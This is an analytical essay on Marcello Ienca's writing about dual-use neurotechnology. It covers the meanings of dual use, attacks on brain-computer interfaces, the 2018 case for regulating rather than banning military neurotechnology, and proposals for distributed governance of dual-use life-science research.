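# Marcello Ienca on dual-use neurotechnology and emerging dual-use risks

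## What dual use means and how the term came to cover brain devices

Knowledge or technology is dual-use if it can serve both civilian and military ends, or both beneficial and harmful ones. Writers have long applied the term to nuclear reactors, chemicals and germs. In the past fifteen years or so, a smaller literature has extended it to neurotechnology, meaning devices and procedures that record, interpret or alter nervous system activity. Over the same period, other writers have extended it to gene editing and software.

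Marcello Ienca is a bioethicist who has contributed to that literature since the mid-2010s, nearly always with co-authors. In 2016, he and Pim Haselager published an article on attacks on brain devices. He published two more articles in 2018, one on military neurotechnology with Fabrice Jotterand and Bernice Elger (*Neuron*, January) and one on the governance of dual-use research in general with Effy Vayena (December). He and Jean-Marc Rickli added artificial intelligence to these topics in a 2021 chapter.

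### Two meanings of one term

In arms control, dual use refers to technologies meant for civilian application that can also serve military purposes, as Lentzos (2015) explains in *Dual use in biology and biomedicine*. European export law uses this meaning. EUR-Lex's summary of the current regulation, *Dual use export controls*, defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, that can be used for both civil and military purposes. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) adds items that can contribute to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. Exporters need a licence for anything on the EU's list, whose latest update came out on 19 November 2026, according to AEB's guide for exporters, *Check your material master*. EU research funding makes the same distinction between civil and military. In this sense, dual use depends on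 who could use a technology and for what purpose, whether or not anyone intends harm.

Life scientists mostly use "dual use" in a different sense. In 2004, three years after letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States, the US National Research Council introduced the phrase "dual use dilemma" for beneficial research whose results people could misuse to cause harm. The US government then created an oversight label, dual use research of concern (DURC). The World Health Organization (WHO) applies it to life-science research that is intended for benefit but that someone might easily misapply to do harm. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) used a narrower definition. Its page *Dual-Use Research*, as it stood in 2017, limited DURC to work that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge or products that someone could directly misapply to pose "a significant threat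 with broad potential consequences" to public health, agriculture, the environment or national security.

The WHO's test depends on how easy the misuse would be, while the NIH's also depends on how much damage it would do. A finding that made it easy to injure one patient at a time would meet the WHO's test but probably not the NIH's. This difference becomes important when the subject is implants rather than epidemics.

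*Dual use in the 21st century* (Ienca and Vayena, 2018) describes powered exoskeletons that help patients with neuromuscular disorders to move and help soldiers to load and unload supplies. These uses make exoskeletons dual-use in the civil–military sense found in export law. But a soldier who unloads a truck with an exoskeleton is not misusing it, so these uses alone do not make it dual-use in the benefit–harm sense. Researchers have criticised the DURC label for this kind of imprecision, and some critics would drop the term "dual use" altogether.

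### The bird flu papers

The model case for the second meaning began in late 2011. Two research groups, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had papers due to appear in *Science* and *Nature* on laboratory-made forms of the bird flu virus H5N1. People seldom caught H5N1, but about half of those with a recorded infection had died, and the new forms could pass between mammals. Defenders of the work expected it to help health authorities detect and prepare for a pandemic, while critics feared that the papers would help someone start one.

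Ienca and Vayena present the case as an editor's dilemma. The editor could publish information that malevolent people might use to make others ill, or decline to publish it and censor science. Neither choice upholds both public safety and the freedom and openness of science.

This account slightly simplifies the history. The US government's biosecurity advisory board first recommended publishing the papers without the key details. In January 2012 the researchers announced a voluntary moratorium on this line of work, which they planned for 60 days but kept up for about a year. Meanwhile a WHO meeting of experts favoured full publication, the advisory board approved revised versions, and both papers appeared in 2012 while the moratorium was still in force. Whether anyone should do such experiments at all was a separate question that was harder to settle, and it soon involved more than the risk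 of terrorism.

### Whether accidents count as misuse

In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention disclosed that a mishandled sample might have exposed about 70 employees to anthrax. After that and similar incidents, much of the debate over risky virus research shifted to laboratory safety. Definitions of "dual use" differ on whether they include accidents.

According to Ienca and Vayena, traditional definitions of dual-use research of concern (DURC), including the WHO's, cover both intentional and accidental misuse, while reports for the British Royal Society and the Dutch research council covered only intentional misuse. The official texts don't divide so clearly. The WHO definition they quote uses only the word "misapplied", which doesn't specify intent. The United States, where the DURC label comes from, had already adopted a narrower definition four years before their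 article. The Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014) defines dual-use research as legitimate research whose results someone could also "intentionally" turn to harmful purposes, and leaves accidental exposure to existing safety rules. The last DURC policy, from 2024, omits "intentionally" in the copy kept by the University of Illinois and refers only to results that people can use "for benevolent or harmful purposes".

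The WHO has not been consistent either. The glossary of its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022) ties dual-use research to intentional misuse, and puts accidents under the wider heading of "biorisk", together with inadvertent and deliberate misuse. But its web page *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research* applies the term "dual-use" to research that people might misuse "either inadvertently or deliberately". *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026), also from the WHO, lists accidents, unintended misuse and deliberate misuse without sorting them. If the glossary takes precedence over the web page, as it ought to, a laboratory spill is a biorisk but not a case of dual use, and the description of the WHO in Ienca and Vayena is no longer accurate and may never have been.

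American policy no longer depends on this argument. On 20 July the United States Government (2026) replaced the DURC rules with a policy that forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which is roughly work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. The definition covers research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven listed outcomes, and that could have significant negative consequences for society. It applies whether the harm would come from deliberate misuse or an accident. An NIH notice of 28 July, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), keeps projects already flagged as potentially of this kind paused until the NIH has set its own requirements.

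These American rules mostly don't apply to brain implants. The 2014 policy covered experiments with just 15 listed agents and toxins, and the new ban on dangerous gain-of-function research concerns biological agents (microbes, toxins and their components). A second part of the 2026 policy restricts life-science research abroad, including biomedical research, when it involves countries or entities of concern or lacks adequate oversight. Brain implant research could fall under that part, but mainly because of where it is done and with whom. The WHO has been more explicit about the brain. The foreword to its 2022 framework mentions neuroscience and the associated risk of "manipulating the way we think, move or behave".

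### Devices that read the brain and devices that act on it

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to record the faint electrical activity of large groups of nerve cells. It requires no surgery but gives little detail. A brain-computer interface (BCI) links brain activity directly to a computer or machine. It turns a signal, from an EEG cap or from electrodes inside the skull, into a command for a cursor or an artificial limb. Tennison and Moreno (2012), in *Neuroscience, Ethics, and National Security*, trace the development of BCIs from rats that moved a simple device in the late 1990s, through monkeys that controlled a robotic arm, to a pilot study of the BrainGate implant, in which a person with tetraplegia could still control a cursor 1,000 days after the operation.

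Deep brain stimulation works in the other direction, with an implanted device sending electrical signals through electrodes that a surgeon places far below the brain's surface. Doctors use it for Parkinson's disease, other movement disorders and some chronic pain, when less invasive treatments have failed. Transcranial stimulation acts from outside the skull, using either magnetic pulses or a weak, steady current between electrodes on the head. It changes how readily the nerve cells underneath fire, and in some experiments people have briefly done better on tests of memory or learning.

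One device can work in both directions. A prosthetic hand, for example, might respond to signals from the brain and send touch signals back.

### What the military wanted from neuroscience

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, received about $240 million for cognitive neuroscience in the fiscal year 2011, more than twice what the Army, Navy and Air Force received combined. Tennison and Moreno describe it as unusual that civilian laboratories were ahead in neuroscience and the military was trying to learn what it could from them. The internet, by contrast, began as a military project and later spread to civilians. They sort the military's interests in neuroscience into three categories: brain-computer interfaces, warfighter enhancement, and deception detection and interrogation.

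In the first category, DARPA had funded work on a "cognitive cockpit", which would record a pilot's brain activity and adjust the aircraft's displays to it, for instance by sending a message to whichever sense was least busy. Another project aimed to develop binoculars that would register the brain's response to danger before the soldier was aware of the danger.

Enhancement means raising a healthy person's abilities above the normal level, and in 2012 much of it relied on pills. The use of amphetamines against fatigue drew public attention in 2003 through the case of two American pilots who had taken them and mistakenly killed four Canadian soldiers in Afghanistan. Brain stimulation was emerging as an alternative. In 2009 the National Research Council had advised the Army to study magnetic stimulation as a remedy for fatigue, and researchers with military funding were trying to develop ultrasound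 stimulators small enough for a helmet. Tennison and Moreno's main ethical concern here is consent. Students may feel pressure from rivals to take a stimulant before an exam, but American military law requires soldiers to accept medical interventions that make them fit for duty.

The evidence was weakest for detecting lies. The old polygraph measures stress, which is only a stand-in for deception. Its proposed successors measure brain activity, either through scans or through an EEG signal that appears when a person recognises something meaningful, and companies were already selling both. Yet a 2008 National Research Council report, to which Moreno had contributed, cautioned that brain measurements do not directly reveal psychological states either. Tennison and Moreno warn more generally that scientists want validation while security agencies want tools they can deploy, so a tool of this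 sort may be used in interrogations before anyone knows whether it works.

The scheme is rough because its first category names a kind of device and the other two name purposes, so a BCI that drives a soldier's exoskeleton belongs in two categories. It is still a useful list of what a state might want from neuroscience, but it omits people who already have a device in or on their head and could be attacked through it.

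### Brain devices as targets

Ienca and Haselager (2016), in *Hacking the brain*, took up that omission, which Ienca (2015) had already outlined in a similarly titled conference abstract, *Hacking the Brain*. They argue that because BCIs are computer systems and can have the same weaknesses, computer crime can extend to them, and they call this "neurocrime". The form that concerns them most is malicious brain-hacking, the illicit access to and manipulation of neural information and computation. They argue that such an attack would be worse than the theft of a password because the brain's computation underlies thought, behaviour and people's capacity to determine their own lives. They conclude that designers and regulators should build in safeguards early. Protecting brains, brain devices and brain data against misuse is generally called neurosecurity.

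Some harms come from disclosure, because an intruder could secretly collect brain signals that may reveal what a person recognises or prefers. Others come from loss of control, because an attacker might stop a device from doing what its user intends, or take it over. Ienca and Haselager distinguish stopping a device from taking it over because losing command of oneself may be traumatic in a way that a malfunction is not. Ienca and Vayena later observed of medical implants in general that even a crude attack can harm patients who depend on a device, simply by stopping it.

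Mental privacy is a person's protection against unwanted access to brain data and to what it reveals about the mind. Mental integrity is protection against harmful, unwanted alteration of brain activity and mental states. These terms correspond fairly well to devices that read brain activity and devices that act on it. The label "brain-hacking" is somewhat too broad because it also covers attacks that only hack a device, such as stealing an EEG recording or steering a BCI user's wheelchair off course. Those attacks do real harm, but tampering directly with the brain's activity requires a device that stimulates it.

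In 2016, the experimental evidence was also stronger for some risks than for others. Martinovic and colleagues had shown in 2012 that an attack on a BCI could extract private information more successfully than random guessing. The more serious scenarios, in which an attacker takes over a device and thereby controls part of a person's behavior, were extrapolations from known weaknesses, and Ienca and Haselager kept to the wording "potentially vulnerable".

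Brain-hacking is dual use only in the benefit–harm sense, because the attacker is a criminal and no army needs to be involved. The typical victim is a single patient, so brain-hacking would be unlikely to have met the NIH's threshold of broad consequences even if the NIH's rules had covered devices.

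## The 2018 case for regulating military neurotechnology instead of banning it

After writing about criminal attacks on brain devices, Ienca turned to military research. In *From Healthcare to Warfare and Reverse*, published in *Neuron* in 2018, Ienca, Jotterand and Elger argue that military funding and new ways of misusing brain devices show dual use to be a problem "inherent to neuroscience". They reject an outright ban and propose a neurosecurity framework, meaning a biosecurity framework made for neuroscience. This account relies on the article's abstract, a statement from their university and Ienca's later writing, not on the full text.

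### The argument against a ban

The argument appears in its shortest form in the University of Basel's *From Healthcare to Warfare* (2018), the press statement on the article. As premises and a conclusion, it runs roughly like this:

1. Populations are ageing and brain disorders are becoming more common, so patients increasingly need investment in neurotechnology.
2. A ban could delay new technology for people who need it, such as Alzheimer's patients or people with spinal injuries.
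3. A ban could also push military experiments underground.
4. Regulation can reduce the risks at a lower cost than a ban.
5. Therefore states should regulate military neurotechnology, and an outright ban has no ethical justification.

The university's statement only implies the comparison with regulation, but the conclusion depends on it. Drawbacks alone don't rule out a ban. Nearly every state, for example, accepts the burdens that the chemical weapons ban puts on the chemical industry. Both drawbacks are also only possibilities ("could"), so the strength of the argument depends largely on how likely they are.

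The worry about secrecy is understandable, because outside ethicists can't review a secret research programme and regulators don't know what to regulate. But an army willing to defy a ban may be just as willing to ignore a code of conduct, and armies classify a good deal of legal research. The best defence of the secrecy argument is probably that regulation leaves most of the work lawful, so armies have less to hide. That is plausible for work on artificial limbs but less so for work on interrogation, which security services would want to keep secret under any rules.

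Whether a ban would delay treatment depends on what it covers, and the university's statement is imprecise about this. It refers first to a ban on dual-use technology and later to a ban on military neurotechnology. A ban on all dual-use brain technology would hurt patients because hospitals would lose their stimulators. Hospitals could keep them under a ban on military neurotechnology, which would delay treatment only if patients benefit from research that armies pay for.

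### From the clinic to the army and back

The words "and Reverse" in the article's title point to such a link. A technology moves from medicine to the military and then returns to medicine in improved form, a pattern that may be called the circular dynamic of dual use.

EEG and wearable robots can illustrate how this would work. EEG began as a clinical instrument, and engineers can pair it with an exoskeleton so that a patient with weak muscles moves the machine by intending to move. An army might want the same combination for soldiers who carry heavy loads. But soldiers sweat, turn their heads and work far from any technician, so military engineers would need sturdier electrodes and software that better separates the signal from the noise. A hospital could then give the improved version to patients who want to walk outside the clinic.

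*The Limits of Dual Use* (Mahfoud, Aicardi and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of a medical technology that attracted military and security interest. Near-infrared spectroscopy uses a helmet of light sensors to track blood oxygen in the brain, and its first uses were medical. By 2006, researchers funded by DARPA, the US Navy and the Department of Homeland Security were pointing out its potential for detecting deception, partly because the person being examined could move around.

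The evidence that neurotechnology moves from warfare back to medicine is less clear. DARPA has invested heavily in brain implants that would control artificial limbs for wounded soldiers, and paralysed civilians could use similar implants. But this work had a medical purpose from the start. Military funding for medicine helps patients, but it doesn't require the technology to be used in warfare first.

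### What military money adds

Even if a treatment came out of a military programme, patients might have got it anyway. A ban would harm patients only to the extent that they gain more with military research than they would without it.

In 2012, Tennison and Moreno described a civilian lead in neuroscience, which suggests that the difference may often be small. In *Neurotechnology in the Military Domain*, a primer for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Mantellassi and Madziwa (2025) also see civilian applications as the main driver of the field. But they credit military agencies such as DARPA with breakthrough innovations, so the difference is unlikely to be zero.

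The harm a ban would do to patients probably also varies by disease. The primer lists lost limbs, lost mobility, traumatic brain injury and post-traumatic stress disorder as the injuries that interest armed forces. Spinal injuries fit that list well. Alzheimer's disease, the university's other example, mostly affects people long past military age, so a ban would probably harm those patients less.

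The 2018 paper's premise is stronger if defence money would not move to civilian research after a ban. A legislature that cancels a brain research programme at DARPA may spend the money on ships, and patients would then lose all of that programme's benefits. A list of treatments with military origins does not show how a legislature would spend the money.

Howell, who studies how science and medicine shape warfare, raises a more basic objection in an article for The Conversation, rejecting the idea that neuroscience was peaceful until armies "weaponized" it. American clinical neurology grew out of the Civil War. After the Second World War, military money helped establish modern neuroscience at universities such as Harvard and MIT and at military institutes. One of those institutes, the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, originated the idea of studying the brain's anatomy and physiology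 together with psychology or psychiatry.

Howell also doubts that help and harm are as easy to separate as the term "dual use" implies. Researchers use the same interfaces to work on better artificial limbs for veterans and to fly drones, sometimes with the same experimental subjects. Treating a soldier's brain injury helps the soldier and also helps the army send that soldier back to war.

This history partly supports the case against a ban. If medical and military neuroscience developed together, a law separating them would be hard to draft and might harm patients more than the authors feared. But the history also means the circular dynamic has no clear starting point in medicine. Howell also raises the question of what other research scientists might have done if military priorities had not steered their work. The premise about delayed treatment covers only what patients would lose without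 military research, not what they may already be losing because of it.

Rickli and Ienca (2021), in *The Security and Military Implications of Neurotechnology and Artificial Intelligence*, mention Howell's account as a dissent from the phrase "weaponization of neuroscience" but don't answer it. In the same section, they write that neurotechnology "originated in the clinical domain". Both claims can be true, since Howell is writing about a discipline and Rickli and Ienca about devices. For example, EEG could start in a clinic even if the military paid for much of the neuroscience that followed.

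UNIDIR's *Innovations Dialogue 2025* (2026), a UN report on a November 2025 conference in Geneva, later supported Howell's history. It says war has "repeatedly served as a brutal laboratory" for brain science. One speaker, the political scientist Łukasz Kamieński, traced the connection back to discoveries made during a war in 1864.

### Banning particular uses

The authors' objections are to an outright ban. A state could instead forbid a few uses and leave the rest of military neurotechnology alone.

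*Neuroethics of Non-primary Brain Computer Interface* (2018) sorts military interfaces into restorative, augmentative and disruptive ones. Restorative interfaces give back a lost function or stop it from deteriorating further, and augmentative ones add to the abilities of healthy people. Rickli and Ienca explain that some authors call an interface disruptive when its purpose is offensive, such as reading or degrading an enemy's neural activity. The categories were meant for weighing risks to the people who receive the devices, but they could also be the basis for a treaty that bans only disruptive uses.

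Such a ban would avoid most of the harm to patients, because they don't need technology that degrades an enemy's senses. But medical and military research would still overlap. Mantellassi and Madziwa point to techniques that selectively strengthen or erase memories, which have clinical uses but could also help an interrogator abuse prisoners. A ban would therefore have to prohibit specific uses while still allowing the underlying technique.

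Regulation would improve on an outright ban by allowing most research to stay in the open, but a state could still develop the forbidden uses in secret. Inspectors would struggle to tell a prohibited device from a permitted one if the two shared hardware.

Chemical weapons offer a partial precedent. Calmatives incapacitate people by acting on the central nervous system. In 2002, during a hostage crisis in a Russian theatre, many of the rescued hostages died of a fentanyl overdose. Mahfoud and colleagues explain that the Chemical Weapons Convention exempts law enforcement from its prohibition on toxic chemicals, and that some feared this would permit calmatives. In 2015 a paper on behalf of 20 countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, argued against allowing it. In December 2021 the convention's members adopted a formal "understanding" on the aerosolised use of such chemicals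 in law enforcement. States can therefore at least negotiate over one use of one class of drugs without interfering with anaesthesia in hospitals, but they have no equivalent treaty to build on for electrodes and magnetic coils.

Mahfoud and colleagues want to base the whole regulatory system on specific uses. Regulators would look for harmful uses in four domains (political, security, intelligence and military) rather than ask whether a technology is civilian or military. That distinction misses many uses in the first three domains. In a 2015 experiment, for example, researchers applied a weak current to the front of volunteers' brains and found that it reduced their implicit bias against members of another group. A government might want similar methods for less benign purposes, such as managing protests or shaping attitudes towards a minority, and could use them without involving the military.

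This is a good criticism of the label, but it applies less to the *Neuron* framework than one might expect. Ienca, Jotterand and Elger want rules that protect the mental privacy and integrity of "individuals and groups", and a police force or a ministry can violate those as easily as an army can. They differ from Mahfoud and colleagues mostly in starting from what needs protection rather than from who might do the harm and in what setting. Under either approach, regulators still have the hard task of distinguishing legitimate use from misuse. Mahfoud and colleagues concede that this distinction inevitably depends on context, and they don't supply a list of uses to prohibit.

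The ethics division of the Human Brain Project, a large EU-funded research programme, applied related ideas in a 2018 opinion on "responsible dual use", which covers the same four domains. According to *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* (Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues, 2020), the opinion was meant to correct two weaknesses in EU funding rules. The rules required the project to focus exclusively on civil applications, but they didn't rule out results that an army might also use. They also relied on export law's definition of dual use, although much brain research is years away from producing anything a company could export.

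The opinion therefore places responsibility in the "processes and practices" of research. Its test is whether these help or hinder everyone involved, including managers, in anticipating the social consequences of their work and discussing them openly. In practice, scientists and engineers meet ethicists early on to discuss possible uses. Aicardi and colleagues cite the *Neuron* article in support of the wider, benefit–harm meaning of dual use, so people who worked on the project's ethics knew of the article. But the project's rules limited it to civilian research, and its procedures don't bind a defence ministry.

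### The neurosecurity framework and what exists by 2026

The framework combines calibrated regulation, ethical guidelines that include a code of conduct for military research, and efforts to raise awareness among scientists. "Calibrated" presumably means that rules should be stricter for riskier devices, so a hospital stimulator would face lighter controls than a device for interrogation.

Export controls come closest to this idea of regulation. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has asked industry for its views on controlling exports of BCI technology, and the EU has been working on controls specific to neurotechnology. In 2025, Mantellassi and Madziwa described these efforts as preliminary. After its conference, UNIDIR suggested controls on BCIs, high-resolution neural sensors and AI models trained on brain data.

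Export controls bring back a concern about patients raised in the 2018 paper, because a licence requirement can delay a medical device at the border. Mantellassi and Madziwa urge particular care here, and they note that "neurotechnology" covers so many tools that states must first decide which ones to control. Controls also become harder to calibrate as ordinary devices improve. According to UNIDIR, a person can already pilot a drone or a four-legged robot with a commercial wearable. A rule based on what a device can do would therefore cover consumer headsets, while a rule based on intended use would rely on buyers to state their purpose honestly.

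Some existing law also applies. States that have joined Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful, and UNIDIR's report extends this duty to BCIs that play a role in attacks. The biological and chemical weapons conventions cover agents that affect the brain through toxicity, and the means of delivering them. A device that acts by electricity or magnetism might fall outside both conventions. Mantellassi and Madziwa consider entirely new approaches premature.

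Their primer also shows the *Neuron* article's clearest influence on a UN body. It cites the article in four footnotes, including one in support of keeping the weapons conventions flexible enough for "neuro-specific considerations", but none of them concerns the argument against a ban. There is a personal connection too, since Rickli thanks Mantellassi in the 2021 chapter for background research.

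In 2021 Chile became the first country to write "neurorights", legal protections for the mind, into its constitution. It drew on principles for responsible innovation in neurotechnology that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had adopted in 2019. Critics objected that terms such as "mental integrity" are too broad or too contested for courts to apply. This is also a problem for the *Neuron* framework, which relies on "mental integrity" too. In *The Brain as a Battlefield*, Rickli sees the technology's early stage as an opportunity to regulate it. Chile's experience suggests that legislators who act this early may have to write rules before they can say precisely what the rules forbid.

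Civilian guidelines now include the OECD's principles, a French charter from 2022 and a European one from 2025, and the UN Human Rights Council has commissioned guidelines on applying human rights to neurotechnology. On 12 November 2025, UNESCO's General Conference adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. It covers products from design to disposal and addresses states, research organisations and companies, but it is not legally binding, according to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*. In it, UNESCO's members urge governments to protect mental privacy, secure fair access to therapies and prevent misuse in commerce and employment, according to CADE's summary, *UNESCO adopts first global ethical framework for neurotechnology*.

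This work largely leaves out military use. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) lists use "in military or security settings" among the risks of neurotechnology in its announcement of a brochure on the recommendation, but listing a risk does not regulate it. In April 2026, five months after the vote at UNESCO, UNIDIR concluded that governance efforts "have not, so far, considered the military application of neurotechnology". It proposed that states develop human rights guidelines for military neurotechnology, modelled on those that the Human Rights Council is preparing. Such guidelines would be close to the code of conduct that Ienca, Jotterand and Elger called for in 2018.

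Ienca and his co-authors wanted to raise neuroscientists' awareness of how others might use their work, and to have them debate it. The Human Brain Project's ethics dialogues did this within one programme. Diplomats have also begun to pay attention. Switzerland organised a briefing for the UN Security Council in October 2024 that touched on neurotechnology, and UNIDIR's conference a year later drew more than 600 participants, in person and online. Ienca was not among the 17 speakers. UNIDIR still found a gap in language and priorities between scientists and diplomats, and asked states to involve scientists earlier in designing rules.

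Malcolm Dando of the University of Bradford, who has long campaigned for chemical and biological disarmament, has consistently argued for teaching neuroscientists about dual use. But Mahfoud and colleagues report that he doubts whether education can be enough, given the scale of the security problems ahead. An informed scientist can refuse a grant or report a concern, but another laboratory may take the money, and a researcher on a classified project may have nobody outside the project to tell.

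## The 2018 plan for governing dual-use research without a central authority

In December 2018, eleven months after the *Neuron* article, which dealt with one field, Ienca and Vayena reviewed dual-use risks across the life sciences in the *Swiss Medical Weekly*. They argue that these risks now come from too many fields and too many people for any one authority to oversee. They propose distributed governance, in which many public and private bodies share oversight at several levels without a central authority.

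### More fields, digital threats and more people

For over two decades, the debate on dual use was mostly about viruses and bacteria. Ienca and Vayena think this focus is too narrow because dual-use problems have spread to other fields, threats have become digital, and more kinds of people can do the research.

Gene editing is their most alarming example of a new field. CRISPR/Cas9, a fairly simple tool for changing chosen genes, might one day correct inherited disorders such as cystic fibrosis, or alter mosquitoes to control malaria. Someone might also use it to make a pathogen more dangerous. In a 2016 threat assessment, James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, listed genome editing among weapons of mass destruction, alongside North Korea's nuclear tests and Syria's chemical weapons.

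Exoskeletons and medical implants are less likely to cause a global disaster. Researchers who build exoskeletons for patients should still expect armies to use their results, and Ienca and Vayena consider this military use hard to reverse. The US Food and Drug Administration warned in August 2017 that attackers could drain the batteries of several widely used pacemakers or send them malicious commands. More than 450,000 patients had the affected devices, which made the flaw a public health problem.

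As examples of digital threats, the article cites the WannaCry attack, which locked patient data in Britain's National Health Service and demanded payment in cryptocurrency, and an attack on the drug company Merck that reused code from the US National Security Agency (NSA). It dates both to 2016, but WannaCry struck in May 2017 and the Merck attack, known as NotPetya, in June. The Merck case is also a strange example of dual use, because the NSA wrote its code to break into computers, so the attackers didn't turn beneficial research to harm. Encryption, which WannaCry used against hospitals, fits the definition better.

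The new people are mainly do-it-yourself biologists, who often work in garages with home-built equipment and no formal training. Some experiment on themselves, for instance by injecting gene-editing tools or running a weak current through their own heads. The FBI has sent staff to their conferences since 2010. Ienca and Vayena value citizen science and don't presume that hobbyists are dangerous. But they claim that, other things being equal, as more people gain access to scientific knowledge, it becomes more likely that some of them will have bad intentions.

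### Why early review is unreliable

Ienca and Vayena say that, ideally, someone would weigh a project's risks and benefits before it starts. This is difficult because of the Collingridge dilemma. People can't easily predict a technology's effects until it is well developed and widely used, but by then they depend on it, and regulators find it harder to control.

Suppose an ethics committee reviews a proposal for a better electrode to help patients steer an exoskeleton. It can't know whether an army will want the electrode, or for what. If the committee waits until soldiers are wearing the device, the army will already have signed contracts and trained staff, and the committee's doubts will count for little.

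Reviewers could instead rely on what they know, such as a technology's history and practical uses, but Ienca and Vayena see problems with this too. It disadvantages basic research, whose benefits are hard to measure in advance, and it may overlook improvements in safety.

Early review is still useful despite the dilemma, since a committee can tell from a proposal that an experiment is meant to make a virus spread more easily. But the dilemma is a good reason to review projects repeatedly, as results come in. Ienca and Vayena call for "adaptive" governance, yet their concrete measures for professional scientists mostly apply when a researcher seeks funding or submits a paper. They don't say who would review the project again between those two points, which may be years apart.

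### The plan from the laboratory upwards

The lowest level of the article's plan consists of universities, ethics committees, advisory boards and regional funding agencies. They would give researchers, including amateurs, short and clear codes of conduct. They would also treat attention to dual use as a scientific merit, and keep well-meaning people who handle pathogens or malware from being treated as criminals. This level would also include export controls on weaponised components, modelled on those for cyberweapons.

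Export controls don't belong in a plan without a central authority, because states issue the licences. They can also be a clumsy way to govern research. In *Life scientists' views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research*, Engel-Glatter and Ienca recount how the Dutch government applied export law to one of the H5N1 bird flu papers in 2012. It was the first time anyone had used that law to control the publication of a scientific paper, and experts in non-proliferation and science rejected the approach as unfeasible.

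At the national level, funding agencies such as the Swiss National Science Foundation could require applicants to follow a code of conduct. They could also add a biosecurity section to the application form, next to the declaration of conflicts of interest. Engel-Glatter and Ienca suggest that applicants use it to explain why the work is worth doing despite its risks and what precautions they will take. Ienca and Vayena want it to also cover digital risks. In the United Kingdom, two public research councils and the Wellcome Trust, a private charity, already had such a requirement. Such a requirement is cheap and easy to introduce, but Engel-Glatter and Ienca acknowledge that funders still have to work out what expertise they need to judge the answers.

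Researchers who submit a paper might have to tell the peer reviewers about any harm it could do to society, including harm from its algorithms. The Future of Computing Academy, part of the world's largest computing society, proposed this. Reviewers can see actual results, so they have less to guess at than a funding committee does. But by then the research is finished, and they can only influence what the researchers publish.

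Each research community would also adapt the general rules to its own methods and warn its members about misuse. Ienca and Vayena give neuroscience as an example, so the neurosecurity framework in the *Neuron* article is one field's version of a much larger plan.

The plan is least detailed at the international level, which is surprising for a proposal about "global governance". Ienca and Vayena mention the EU's guide for applicants whose research might have dual uses and praise a new international coalition that funds work against epidemics. They name the United Nations as an example of an international body but don't give it a task.

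Ienca and Vayena are clearer about what regulators should avoid. Researchers can't comply with rules that are too strict, while rules that are too loose leave honest researchers unsure what to do and do little to deter malicious ones. They also oppose global bans, partly because of the circular dynamic described in the *Neuron* article and partly because research on attacks can help defenders, as when ethical hackers break into a system to find its flaws before criminals do.

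### A home biologist under two sets of rules

Amateurs don't usually apply for grants or submit their plans to ethics committees, so they would escape most of these measures. Germany deals with amateurs through a 1990 licensing law, and Ienca and Vayena suggest a public registry.

German law, as Ienca and Vayena describe it, prohibits genetic engineering outside a licensed facility. A hobbyist in Leipzig who put a gene for a glowing protein into harmless bacteria at home would therefore break the law. In 2017 the responsible federal office warned that offenders faced a fine of €50,000 or up to three years in prison. Hobbyists can apply for a licence, but they might struggle to meet all the conditions. Ienca and Vayena fear that such laws could end citizen science.

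Under the proposal, a hobbyist could keep working at home after describing the project and its possible risks in a free online registry. The authorities could fine anyone who had certain equipment but no entry in the registry. The article's examples of such equipment are incubators for growing cells and PCR machines, which copy DNA.

This hobbyist would be much better off under the registry. A neighbour who uses a PCR machine only to check which species of fish a restaurant is serving might be worse off. The licensing law, as the article describes it, wouldn't apply to the neighbour, who isn't engineering anything, but under the registry they could be fined for not registering the machine.

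Ienca and Vayena concede that a registry would not eliminate malicious users, but they hope it would help the police tell them apart from harmless ones. It could do so if the police happened to find the equipment of someone who had failed to register. But a careful criminal could register a harmless project and work on something else, and the entry might even make the police less suspicious. A public list of risky projects could also give malicious users ideas, which is a smaller version of the dilemma the H5N1 editors faced.

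The equipment rule is even less useful for brain devices. A person can stimulate their own brain with little more than a battery and two electrodes, and no government will fine people for failing to register such common items.

### Who would coordinate the system

Ienca and Vayena leave the enforcement and implementation of their principles to later work. That is reasonable for a review article, but these are the hardest problems for a system without a central authority.

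They give several reasons for not having a central authority. They argue persuasively that a single authority would struggle to follow fields as different as synthetic biology and medical implants, and that the same procedure is unlikely to suit both a lone biohacker and a government agency. They also expect a decentralised system to be less exposed to national influence, but this is more doubtful because national governments pay for many of the bodies in the plan, and only a legislature could make the registry compulsory.

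The article envisages links between the levels, with national rules harmonising local ones. It doesn't specify who would catch a project that each of two agencies had left to the other. It suggests that distributed ledgers, the technology behind cryptocurrencies, could support decentralised governance. A ledger lets many parties keep a common record without trusting any one of them, but people would still have to judge whether an experiment is too dangerous.

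How much the lack of a central authority matters depends on the hazard. A country that neglects the security of its pacemakers mostly endangers its own patients, but one that neglects the security of research on an airborne virus puts people everywhere at risk, however careful their own governments have been. Ienca and Vayena cite the differences between threats as an argument against a central authority, but those differences may support binding international minimum rules for contagious pathogens, with distributed oversight for most other things.

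A later paper, *Limiting open science?*, repeats the three trends almost word for word and also favours bottom-up governance. It proposes technology to monitor research on pathogens, discussions with outsiders during research, and measures aimed at personnel. These measures apply at levels from the laboratory bench to institutional decisions, so they don't solve the problem of coordination between countries either.

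### What scientists in Switzerland thought

Governance from below depends on scientists being willing to take part. Ienca had some evidence on this from his study with Sabrina Engel-Glatter. Between October 2012 and February 2013, soon after the H5N1 papers came out, she interviewed 19 life scientists working in Switzerland. They ranged from doctoral students to full professors, and all worked in microbiology, virology or cell biology. The interviews lasted about an hour and covered dual use, regulation, the H5N1 papers and an earlier experiment on mousepox.

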